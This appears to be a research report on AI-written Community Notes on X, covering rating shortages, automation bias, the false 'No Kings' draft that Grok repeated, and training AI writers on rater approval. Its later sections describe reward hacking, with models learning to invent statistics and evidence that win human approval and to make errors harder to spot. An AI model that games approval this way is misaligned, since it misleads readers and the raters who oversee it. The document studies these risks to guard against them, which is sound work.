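The same falsehood often appears in many posts, and raters may have to judge a separate note on each. The Los Angeles vote rumour drew 60 notes on 29 posts. If a single approved note could cover all 29, the minimum number of ratings needed would fall from 290 to ten. X has done this for images since 2023, when Social Media Today reported that a note on an image would automatically appear on other posts with a matching image. Meta reuses approved notes on identical or nearly identical posts if contributors agree.

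Reusing a note works best when the picture itself is fake. A genuine photograph may be misleading under one caption and accurate under another, so a note that people approved for the first post would be wrong on the second. Grouping would not have helped the Los Angeles corrections, which had plenty of ratings but failed because raters disagreed.

Laprevotte would get more out of the ratings people have already given. His rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has shown before. The rule compares notes on eight measures, including the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side of the political divide. The note must also have support worth at least about eight typical ratings, and no rejected note may have evidence as strong on every measure. It must still pass when one imaginary, strongly hostile rating is added.

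He tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It approved 35,945 that X had not shown, which would have increased the number on display by 39% without any extra ratings. When both systems approved a note, his did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

To check the quality of these additions, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters found the additions helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes that X published. About a third of the notes approved early under the rule no longer qualified on the final ratings, so X would need to keep checking them. The rule also makes it easier to get bad notes published. In his simulations, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. But a single hostile account could block only 5.6% of the notes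 it targeted, down from 24.4%.

Smaller tasks might also bring in more volunteers. With collaborative notes, people propose changes to an AI draft, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* suggests that this may make it easier to take part. But somebody still has to judge each new version, so the format could increase the demand for ratings as well as the number of volunteers.

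### Rewarding raters

The main reward for rating well is currently permission to write notes, which matters little to someone who only wants to rate. Wack and colleagues observe that unofficial leaderboards highlight prolific writers, but none track raters. Each rater can also skip the hard notes, because thousands of others could rate them equally well.

The R Street Institute recommends badges and public recognition for accurate raters, then extra features, and possibly free subscriptions to X's paid service. It also proposes AI raters to help sort the queue, which would end the rule that only people rate. The institute accepts that material rewards carry the highest risk of gaming. If X paid by volume, raters would have a reason to rush through easy notes. Paying for accuracy would draw them towards obvious scams, where a good record is easy to build, and away from plausible claims that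 take half an hour to check. To ease the shortage, X would have to pay extra for rating notes on these harder claims.

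## Whether human reviewers catch wrong drafts

Paying people to rate difficult notes would achieve little if they could not tell wrong notes from right ones. In the autumn of 2025, CJR found many AI notes that were inaccurate or left out crucial context. Raters blocked one that dated an incident involving ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another that called the sitting president a "private citizen".

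Those mistakes were easy to catch because reviewers didn't need to look up who the president is. A plausible mistake with three links under it is harder to catch. The best evidence on how people handle such mistakes comes from laboratories and hospitals.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists studied it in the 1990s, when automated aids were spreading through aircraft cockpits, and distinguished two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that look for security flaws in software, gives the usual definitions. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's incorrect advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not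 flag, such as a fire the pilot doesn't notice because no light came on.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. If that is right, people can over-rely on a machine without believing it is infallible, because checking it competes with other things they want to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some people trust the system's judgement above their own. It also finds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

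A rater makes an error of commission by marking a false note helpful. Errors of omission can arise when a rater overlooks a fact that the note leaves out, or when contributors stop looking for misleading posts that no AI writer has picked. Raters do notice some missing facts. In Li and Bakker's data, they cited "missing key points" in 38.4% of critical ratings of AI notes, about the same as for human notes on the same posts (39.0%). But these figures cannot include the gaps that raters overlooked.

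### Judging claims with a model's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a rater's task. Eighty paid online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection written to fool people. One group saw only the claims, and a second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), which had the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

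| Share of claims people judged correctly | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People took about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanations and two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was much the same. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on the claims ChatGPT got wrong as on the others, which suggests that they did not notice anything wrong.

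The readers' review may not have added anything. Out of 100 claims, ChatGPT would get 22 wrong, and readers would correct about eight of those. They would also overrule it on about ten of the 78 it got right. Someone who believed every explanation would have scored 78%, four points higher than the readers who used their own judgement.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and today's models would get far fewer of these claims wrong. That would raise people's overall score, but they might be no better at catching the remaining errors, which could easily be subtler than GPT-3.5's.

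Si and colleagues tested two remedies on the other participants. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim, and another saw its explanation together with the Wikipedia passages. Both groups were significantly less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who had only the passages. For a rater, opening a note's links is the equivalent of reading the passages. If that also takes two and a half minutes, it takes longer than the minute and a half that the R Street Institute allows for a whole rating.

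In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues studied how faulty AI fact-checks affect readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants ChatGPT's verdict on each one. ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5, correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it called four of the true ones false and expressed uncertainty about 13.

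Overall, these verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by about nine. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones, where ChatGPT was weakest.

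The participants were readers who had not been asked to approve the fact-checks, so the study is more useful for judging the harm an error does than how often reviewers miss one. If X shows a wrong note under an accurate post, some readers will probably stop believing the post.

### Physicians and flawed advice

Online workers may not care much. Trials with physicians test people who have expertise and a professional habit of checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

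The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the overall gap of 11.6 points means that they scored about 23 points lower on the flawed ones, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their 72 physicians also had AI training and saw six cases, this time with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was flawed in three of them. Half of the physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than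 the group without warnings, though the plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested both warnings together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed physicians which cases to doubt. With only a general accuracy figure, they have to find the errors themselves. X already labels AI notes on the rating form, but the label doesn't distinguish good notes from bad ones. AI tools that check individual notes for raters would be more like the traffic light.

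Physicians also review AI-drafted documents, which is closer to an editor's work. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a passage about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but these were probably minor, because the physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the same notes by hand. One invented passage is too few to estimate how often physicians catch errors.

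*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a more impressive result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often make a sentence read oddly, a clue that reviewers don't get from a fluent false statement. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

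People seem to review more carefully when they have a reason to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The four that found no bias all tested experts on the kind of task they did at work. The survey suggests that missing incentives explain much of the bias. That may be partly right, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial were also experts and still followed bad advice, although their patients were imaginary.

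Note raters are somewhere in between. They choose what to rate and care enough to do it without pay, but many have no expertise in the subject, and one careless rating has little consequence for them. They may also be in a hurry. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, time pressure should make automation bias worse, but none of these trials compared reviewers under different time limits.

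Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is a promising remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. X could ask raters whether a post is misleading, and why, before showing them the proposed note. The extra question would slow each rating, a drawback when many notes already lack ratings.

### What missed errors do to 1,000 drafts

Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers approve half of the correct drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. The public then sees 475 correct notes and 10 wrong ones, so about 2% of the published notes are wrong, compared with 5% of the drafts.

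If automation bias doubles the approval rate for wrong drafts from 20% to 40%, the number of wrong notes on display also doubles. Ten times as many drafts would produce ten times as many wrong notes, even though the percentages stay the same.

| Drafts | Share of wrong drafts approved | Right notes shown | Wrong notes shown | Share of shown notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 475 | 10 | 2.1% |
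| 1,000 | 40% | 475 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 4,750 | 100 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 4,750 | 200 | 4.0% |

The two changes could easily happen together, because reviewers with ten times as many drafts can give less attention to each one. The number of wrong notes would then rise from 10 to 200, while the error rate rose only from 2% to 4%. A platform that tracked only the error rate might not be very alarmed.

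The error rate among shown notes depends on how much more likely reviewers are to approve a right draft than a wrong one, not on how strict they are overall. If the reviewers in the first row approved only 10% of right drafts and 4% of wrong ones, they would show 95 right notes and two wrong ones, and 2.1% of shown notes would still be wrong. Raters on X approve only about one in ten of the Community Writer's notes, which shows that they are strict, but they could be just as strict and still be poor at spotting factual errors.

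A platform can keep its error rate low even as its reviewers grow careless, as long as the AI writer improves quickly enough. If only 25 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers approved 40% of those, the public would again see 10 wrong notes. The danger is that the reviewers will be out of practice if the AI writer starts making a new kind of mistake.

### Ten raters and one shared mistake

The example treats review as a single decision, but Community Notes needs several people to approve each note. In principle, this protects very well against wrong notes. Suppose X shows a note if at least eight of ten raters approve it, and each rater approves 90% of right notes and 20% of wrong ones. If the raters make their mistakes independently, X will show 93% of the right notes and only about one in 12,800 of the wrong ones.

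Now suppose all ten check the note by asking the same chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, all ten are wrong, so they provide no more protection than one rater. X will then show one wrong note in five.

Even a much weaker connection between the raters lets many more wrong notes through. Suppose a shared source misleads all ten raters about one wrong note in ten, and each rater independently has an 11% chance of approving any other wrong note. The average rater still approves 20% of wrong notes, but X now shows one in ten of them instead of one in 12,800. Adding more raters won't help, because the shared source misleads them too.

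The bridging algorithm guards against one important kind of shared mistake. People on the same political side tend to be wrong about the same things, so approval from both sides is better evidence than approval from ten people on one side. But the algorithm cannot detect a mistake that both sides make, for example because nobody opened the links or because people on both sides consulted the same chatbot.

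In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok's account on X, so some contributors do rely on the chatbot. Because the Community Writer drafts its notes with versions of Grok, a rater who asks Grok about one of them may be consulting much the same model that wrote it. A rater who believes a mistaken note may also use it to judge other notes on the same post, which can spread the mistake.

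### The No Kings draft

The false note about the Boston protest shows how an unapproved draft can mislead people trying to check it. MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of the crowd on Boston Common at about 11:35 a.m. on 18 October 2025. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed the time with a television monitoring service and found similar footage on four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire.

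A clip spread on X, and an AI writer drafted a note that began, "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally". The draft acknowledged that the real rally had been large. According to Copeland's *Examining AI 'hallucinations' and Sunday's Gaza blasts*, from the BBC's verification team, none of the draft's three links supported the claim that the footage was old. Reverse image searches of several frames found no copies from before the protest.

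On 19 October an account called ThePatriotOasis posted the clip as "the biggest FRAUD in American history", with a screenshot of the draft in one corner. *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (Thompson, 2025), a fact-check for the site Lead Stories, reproduces the text. The screenshot included X's own label, "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". The warning was accurate but evidently did little to stop people from believing the note.

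When users asked Grok about the clip, its answers repeatedly dated the footage to 2017, which made the problem worse. Copeland found that Grok had apparently taken this date from the draft. Anyone who doubted the draft and asked Grok could therefore receive the draft's own claim as if it were independent confirmation. Screenshots of Grok's answers circulated alongside screenshots of the note.

Senator Ted Cruz shared a post by Senator Elizabeth Warren that contained the footage. "Why are Dems dishonestly sending around a video from 2017", he asked. He may have relied on Grok's version as well as the screenshots of the draft, but his office did not answer PolitiFact's questions before publication.

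Other people gave the draft more authority than it had. In *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie*, the Alaskan columnist Cole (2025) transcribes a video in which the commentator Suzanne Downing accused MSNBC of showing fake footage. She said "Community notes researchers" had run reverse image searches and matched the clip to 2017. Viewers had shared her video more than 700 times by the Monday after the protest.

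The corrections arrived fairly quickly. Thompson compared landmarks and found that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the Common, and on 20 October an MSNBC publicist told her that the footage was from the 18th. Grok's later answers gave the correct date, and some cited BBC Verify. But by then the false version had reached a large audience.

The draft in the screenshot was undecided, not rejected, so it can't be counted as an error that raters caught. Some raters may have recognised the mistake, or too few people may have rated the note.

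X's rule controls where a note appears, but a draft could be seen by many contributors before it is approved. The R Street Institute's enrolment data listed 1.4 million participants in March 2026. In the example of 1,000 drafts, reviewers keep 40 of the 50 wrong ones from public display, but contributors can still screenshot any of the 50. However good the raters are, only checks before submission can prevent wrong drafts from spreading this way.

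### Helpful and accurate

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends only partly on whether it is true. Some of the AI notes they rejected were accurate but pointless. A false note that raters find helpful is more worrying. Researchers cannot identify such a note from X's public data, because its ratings may look just like those of a true one.

This limits what the comparisons between AI and human writers can show. The R Street Institute treats its success rate as a measure of quality, and Miller and colleagues judge writers mainly by how often X shows their notes. These figures measure approval well, but if raters missed the difference, an AI writer whose approved notes were 99% accurate could score the same as one whose approved notes were 90% accurate.

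The tag for incorrect information doesn't solve this problem. In Li and Bakker's study, raters ticked it in 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes on the same posts. These percentages aren't error rates. Raters who gave a note full approval could not tick the tag, some who ticked it may have been rejecting a fact they disliked, and errors that nobody noticed aren't counted.

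Raters often praise the sources in AI notes, but this praise is similarly hard to interpret because the R Street Institute's data do not show how many raters opened the links. Every AI note in the data had at least one link, and AI notes averaged 2.2 links, compared with 1.4 for human notes. The No Kings draft had three links and would have looked well sourced to anyone who didn't open them.

When they proposed AI writers, Li and colleagues warned that better models will more easily assemble seemingly robust evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. Training models to win approval could add to the risk.

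Note raters may be warier than the people in Si and colleagues' experiment. They know that an AI wrote the note, they are used to turning notes down, and many joined the programme because they enjoy finding mistakes. But they are also reading fluent text on subjects they may know little about, and no one checks their work. Automation bias among note raters appears to be untested, so it is not known which of these influences is stronger.

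### What an audit could establish

In a study published in 2024, Allen and colleagues examined the accuracy of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues report that the study found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, while Laprevotte gives the figure as 98% and says that medical professionals judged them. Laprevotte also cites research showing that fact-checkers agreed with notes from the Birdwatch period far more often than they disagreed.

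These are very good results, and they count against the view that a crowd of amateurs can't get facts right. But both studies examined notes from before AI writers joined the programme, and the 97% applies to a subject on which authoritative sources are easy to find. There is no known comparable expert audit of the AI notes that X has shown, so their error rate is unknown, although they now make up more than half of the notes on display.

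An audit would not have to be very large. Raters approved about 3,600 of the Community Writer's notes in June 2026, so each percentage point of error would mean about 36 wrong notes a month. If experts checked a random 300 of the approved notes and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. This would cost about $16,500 if each note took an hour to check and experts were paid the R Street Institute's rate of $55.11 an hour. Comparing AI notes with human ones would require a larger sample, roughly 1,100 notes of each kind to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

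Checking only the notes on display can't show whether raters catch errors, because a low error rate could also mean that nearly all the drafts were correct to begin with. Experts would have to check a random sample of drafts before anyone rated them, then compare how often raters approved the right ones and the wrong ones. If few drafts are wrong, the sample would have to be large. Even if it included 50 wrong drafts and raters approved 10 of them, the true approval rate for wrong drafts could be anywhere from about 10% to about a third.

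Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting errors, as the physician trials did. They could recruit contributors to rate old notes in private, alter the facts in some of the notes, and hide the AI label from half of the participants. This would measure how many errors raters miss and whether knowing that an AI wrote a note makes them more careful. Planting errors on X itself would be reckless, because a screenshot of a planted falsehood could spread as the No Kings draft did.

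## Training AI writers on human approval

Nobody has measured how accurate the AI notes on display are, but X publishes hundreds of millions of ratings. A developer who wants a better AI writer therefore has far more evidence about which notes people approve of than about which are accurate. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training models on these ratings through reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

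### From ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that it produces more outputs like those that earned high rewards. RLCF would apply this to notes in four steps:

1. Collect contributors' ratings of past notes, along with each rater's estimated viewpoint.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters with various viewpoints would rate a new draft.
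3. Combine the predicted ratings, using the bridging formula, into the helpfulness score that the draft could expect.
4. Use that score as the reward for the writing model.

Chatbot companies have long used a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It often relies on a small group of people who say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The two methods can favour different drafts. In this example, raters again belong to two camps, and 70% of the people who compare answers for RLHF come from camp A.

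| Draft | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Average approval, 70% from camp A | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 60% | 81% | 0.25 |
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.30 |

A reward based on average approval slightly favours the sharp draft, while RLCF favours the neutral one. If the model adds an invented statistic to the neutral draft and nobody checks it, approval could rise to 85% in both camps. The bridging score would then rise to 0.35, so RLCF would teach the model to invent more statistics. Accuracy affects the reward only as far as raters notice it, a danger Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking".

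*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for an unrelated method. That method trains on citations, as a sign of which research a scientific community received better, and involves no bridging between viewpoints.

### A simulated jury

In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had already built something close to the first three steps. In their system, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 100 candidate summaries of the undecided notes on a post. A neural network developed on 2.1 million past ratings then predicts how each member of a random jury of raters would judge each candidate. Filters remove candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain a link missing from the original notes. The remaining candidate with the highest predicted score becomes the Supernote.

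The network estimates the probability that each juror will rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". At first the team used each juror's most likely rating, which produced too many "helpful" votes and predicted scores that were off by 0.16 on average. Drawing each rating at random according to its probability cut the average error to 0.09, which is still large when a note needs a score of 0.40 to be shown.

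Forty-two Americans, split equally between left and right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate note 61.5% of the time, so selecting notes with the simulated jury improved on summarising alone.

The helpfulness scores were less impressive. De and colleagues used only posts whose Supernote had a predicted score above 0.40, but the Supernotes averaged 0.32 based on participants' ratings, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. Each note had only about five ratings, which may have lowered its score. Selection probably contributed too, because a system that picks the best of 100 candidates using imperfect predictions tends to pick one whose predicted score is too high. RLCF would go further by training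 the writing model itself to produce drafts with high predicted scores, including drafts whose predicted scores are too high.

### What X has deployed

Two parts of the Community Writer resemble RLCF. According to Miller and colleagues, CN Grok's extra training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful". The Helpfulness Rejector, which predicts whether a note will be shown, works roughly like a reward model.

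The main text of their paper omits most of what an outsider would need to judge this training, including the training algorithm, the reward, the amount of data, and whether the models learned to predict raters of different viewpoints separately. The team released training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, but the paper mentions releasing only the prompt for CN Grok.

Miller and colleagues also do not report how well CN Grok performs by itself. The Community Writer's results combine the effects of its training with those of its filters, automatic deletion and early access to posts. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the training because X forbids developers from using its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that X cannot see how outside developers build their AI writers.

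Approval would shape the Community Writer's notes even without CN Grok, because the programs that select and delete notes also learned from past ratings. If raters regularly overlook a kind of error, none of these programs has probably learned to catch it.

### Drafts that contributors help to revise

Developers can learn from a rating whether people liked a note, but not how to fix it. Contributors can also explain what is wrong with a Collaborative Note, which Grok drafts on request. Grok bases its first draft on the post, the replies and any existing notes, and X scores the draft once it has at least five ratings. Grok then considers the suggestions and any new developments in the story. The software replaces rejected notes fairly readily, but changes a note that is already being shown only for a strong reason, such as an inaccuracy.

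Keith Coleman of X told Engadget that the feature offered "continuous learning from community feedback". Engadget's report does not explain how suggestions would enter Grok's training. A suggestion can improve one note without changing how the model writes later ones.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers every collaborative note from the launch in February 2026 to 5 May. The data contain 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The researchers used a language model to sort 10,458 suggestions by purpose.

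| What the suggestion did | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Disputed a claim in the note | 40.1% |
| Commented on the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note | 21.4% |
| Asked for more context or supplied it | 15.7% |
| Criticised the sources | 7.3% |
| Expressed a personal or moral judgement | 6.7% |
| Objected to AI writing notes | 4.8% |
| Asked for changes to wording or format | 4.1% |

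Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the changes to wording or format, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the personal judgements. This seems sensible, since a model can replace a weak source but can do little with a comment like "Stop doing AI notes". Rewriting a note also can't satisfy someone who thinks the post doesn't need one.

On average, the last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first, though scores often fell from one version to the next. Notes with more versions gained more. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, those that took up a challenge to one of the note's claims gained about 0.085 more than those that did not, roughly a fifth of the 0.40 score needed for display. Revisions with suggestions from people at the political extremes gained slightly less than others.

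These gains may not all be due to the suggestions. Notes with the lowest scores improved most, which would also happen if the first few raters had scored some of them low by chance. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the raters changed along with the text. A fairer test would have Grok revise a random half of the notes without seeing any suggestions.

The scores also measure approval rather than accuracy, although here more accurate notes may often get higher approval. One contributor told Grok that a video came from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who had filmed it. A correction like that could have fixed the No Kings draft. But 48.8% of suggestions contained nothing checkable, and a contributor can also be confident but wrong about a date.

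X showed the public only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, it represents about 345 notes, on at most 3% of the posts. Too few people rated the collaborative notes, with a median of five raters across all versions of a note, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version counts as a new note and starts with no ratings. The researchers suggest carrying ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

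Collaborative notes reached neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts with one had no other proposed note. But their raters were more politically polarised than people who rated other notes, and more active, with an average of 936 ratings each compared with 252. A model trained on these raters' suggestions would learn mainly from the programme's most active members.

### Learning to look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what can happen when models are rewarded for human approval. The researchers trained two small models, now long out of date, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write computer programs. People then judged whether the output was correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more when they judged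 correctly.

For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, the team based the reward on only the two simplest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
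|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. The question-answering model had already invented evidence before training, some of it nonsensical. Afterwards, its invented evidence looked relevant and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' own tests but failed harder ones. The reviewers were making an effort, since they used all the time they had for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

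Later experiments found similar effects with simulated audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to compete for approval in sales, elections and social media. On the social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The 188.6% is a relative increase, so it does not show how common disinformation was to begin with.

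*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which made-up claims are easier to identify. A model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tried to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, but its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. Against an initially sceptical juror, it invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after. Honest methods, such as logical argument, also moved the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from invention.

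Some of the invented claims seem to have been honest mistakes. The model often classified its own invented claims as true when asked to check them, and it became worse at recognising them as training went on. An AI writer could therefore mislead raters without anything like an intent to deceive.

The prosecutor also invented evidence more often when it trained against the sceptical juror (in nearly all trials) than against a neutral one (73%). This is a little worrying for RLCF, because a bridging reward depends on persuading people who would normally reject the note. But real sceptics may also be the most likely to open a link and find that it doesn't support the claim.

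Nobody has shown that training on approval has made notes on X more misleading. Note raters can open the sources, several of them must approve each note, and the Community Writer's models are far more capable than those in any of these experiments. Better models make fewer mistakes, though they can also make a mistake look more convincing. Of the three teams, only Wen and colleagues tested real people, and their reviewers judged long passages and difficult programs, whereas a note is a couple of sentences with a link. The experiments establish that the danger is real when approval is the only reward, but nobody knows how much of it remains in the Community Writer.

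### One safe style

Li and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded only for its predicted score would quickly converge on one bland, inoffensive style. Even without such training, a few AI writers can make notes more alike by writing so many of them, because one model's style can now appear under thousands of posts. Miller and colleagues compare writers by speed, approval and subject, but do not measure whether notes have become more alike.

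A fact-check loses little by being written in a plain style. The Supernotes experiment even suggests that writing for broad approval can make notes more informative. Participants thought the Supernotes gave more context, had better sources and were less argumentative. However, those notes drew on several human drafts, and the system could not add new links.

Blandness does more harm when it limits what a note states. Suppose one note calls an election rumour false, and 95% of camp A and 65% of camp B approve of it. Another explains only that counties report votes in batches, and 90% of each camp approve. In the toy model, the first scores 0.30 and stays hidden, while the second scores 0.40 and is shown. RLCF would teach the AI writer to produce the second kind, which is true but leaves readers to work out that the rumour is false. A mild note may still do more good than a blunt one that stays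 hidden, but readers lose out if the AI also writes mildly where both camps would have accepted a plain correction.

Polished writing could also make bad notes harder for raters to spot. In the study by Wen and colleagues, clumsy reasoning helped reviewers spot wrong answers, but they lost that clue after the model was trained. If every note has the same calm tone and tidy links, raters can identify a bad one only by checking the facts.

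### Rewarding variety and accuracy

Li and colleagues propose giving models some reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research, with human notes as examples. This would help the model discover approaches that raters have never seen. But the simulated jury is least reliable for these unfamiliar kinds of notes, so somebody would have to test them on real people. X's quota discourages such tests, because failed experiments would lower the writer's daily limit. X could exempt a small number of labelled experiments from the quota, though volunteers would still have to rate them.

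Variety does not stop a model from inventing facts. That would require a separate reward for accuracy. *RLBFF* describes a general training method that combines human preferences with the precision of rule-based checks. For notes, such checks could cover whether a link opens, whether the linked page contains the figure in the note, and whether the dates match. The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector already compares posts and sources in this way, but it filters finished drafts. It is unclear from the published account whether CN Grok's reward included similar checks.

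Wei and colleagues tested such a penalty by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic that an AI judge found. This cut the number of tactics by more than half, and starting with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model reduced the number further. But the smaller model became only 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% under the original reward. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, the category that includes invented evidence and matters most for notes.

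Teaching the model to recognise invented claims was less useful. It became almost perfect at spotting them but used about as many bad tactics as before. Being able to recognise an unsupported claim evidently does not stop a model from making one when the reward still favours it.

A penalty works only if the checker catches enough inventions. In the earlier example, the invented statistic raised a note's score by 0.05. With a penalty of 0.3, inventing it lowers the score on average if the checker catches it more than one time in six. If the invention raised the score by 0.20, the checker would have to catch it more than two times in three. The checker would probably be a language model too, and training against it could produce inventions that it misses, just as training against hurried reviewers did.

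The Community Writer already has both CN Grok and the general Grok 4.20 draft notes on the same posts, so comparing experts' and raters' verdicts on the unfiltered drafts could also show whether CN Grok has this problem. If raters preferred CN Grok's drafts and experts found them at least as accurate as Grok 4.20's, training on approval would have worked. If raters approved more of CN Grok's wrong drafts than of Grok 4.20's, training would have taught CN Grok to write notes that look right. The two models also have different prompts, so X would need to give them the same one to isolate the effect of training.

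## Whether human approval makes AI-written notes trusted and legitimate

X can tell the public that people approved every note on display, however it trains its AI writers. Li and colleagues based their 2025 proposal on that approval. They argued that trust in Community Notes comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them", and that the programme's legitimacy does too.

A reader trusts a note if she believes it. She considers Community Notes legitimate if she accepts its right to decide which notes appear, even when she thinks a particular note is wrong. An institution with enough public goodwill can survive unpopular decisions. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, the Supreme Court case that settled the 2000 American presidential election. The election was bitterly contested,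 but people complied with the ruling quickly and the court's public standing did not measurably fall.

For a platform to hand the drafting to AI without losing trust or legitimacy, four things should be true:

- Readers trust notes mainly because of who approved them.
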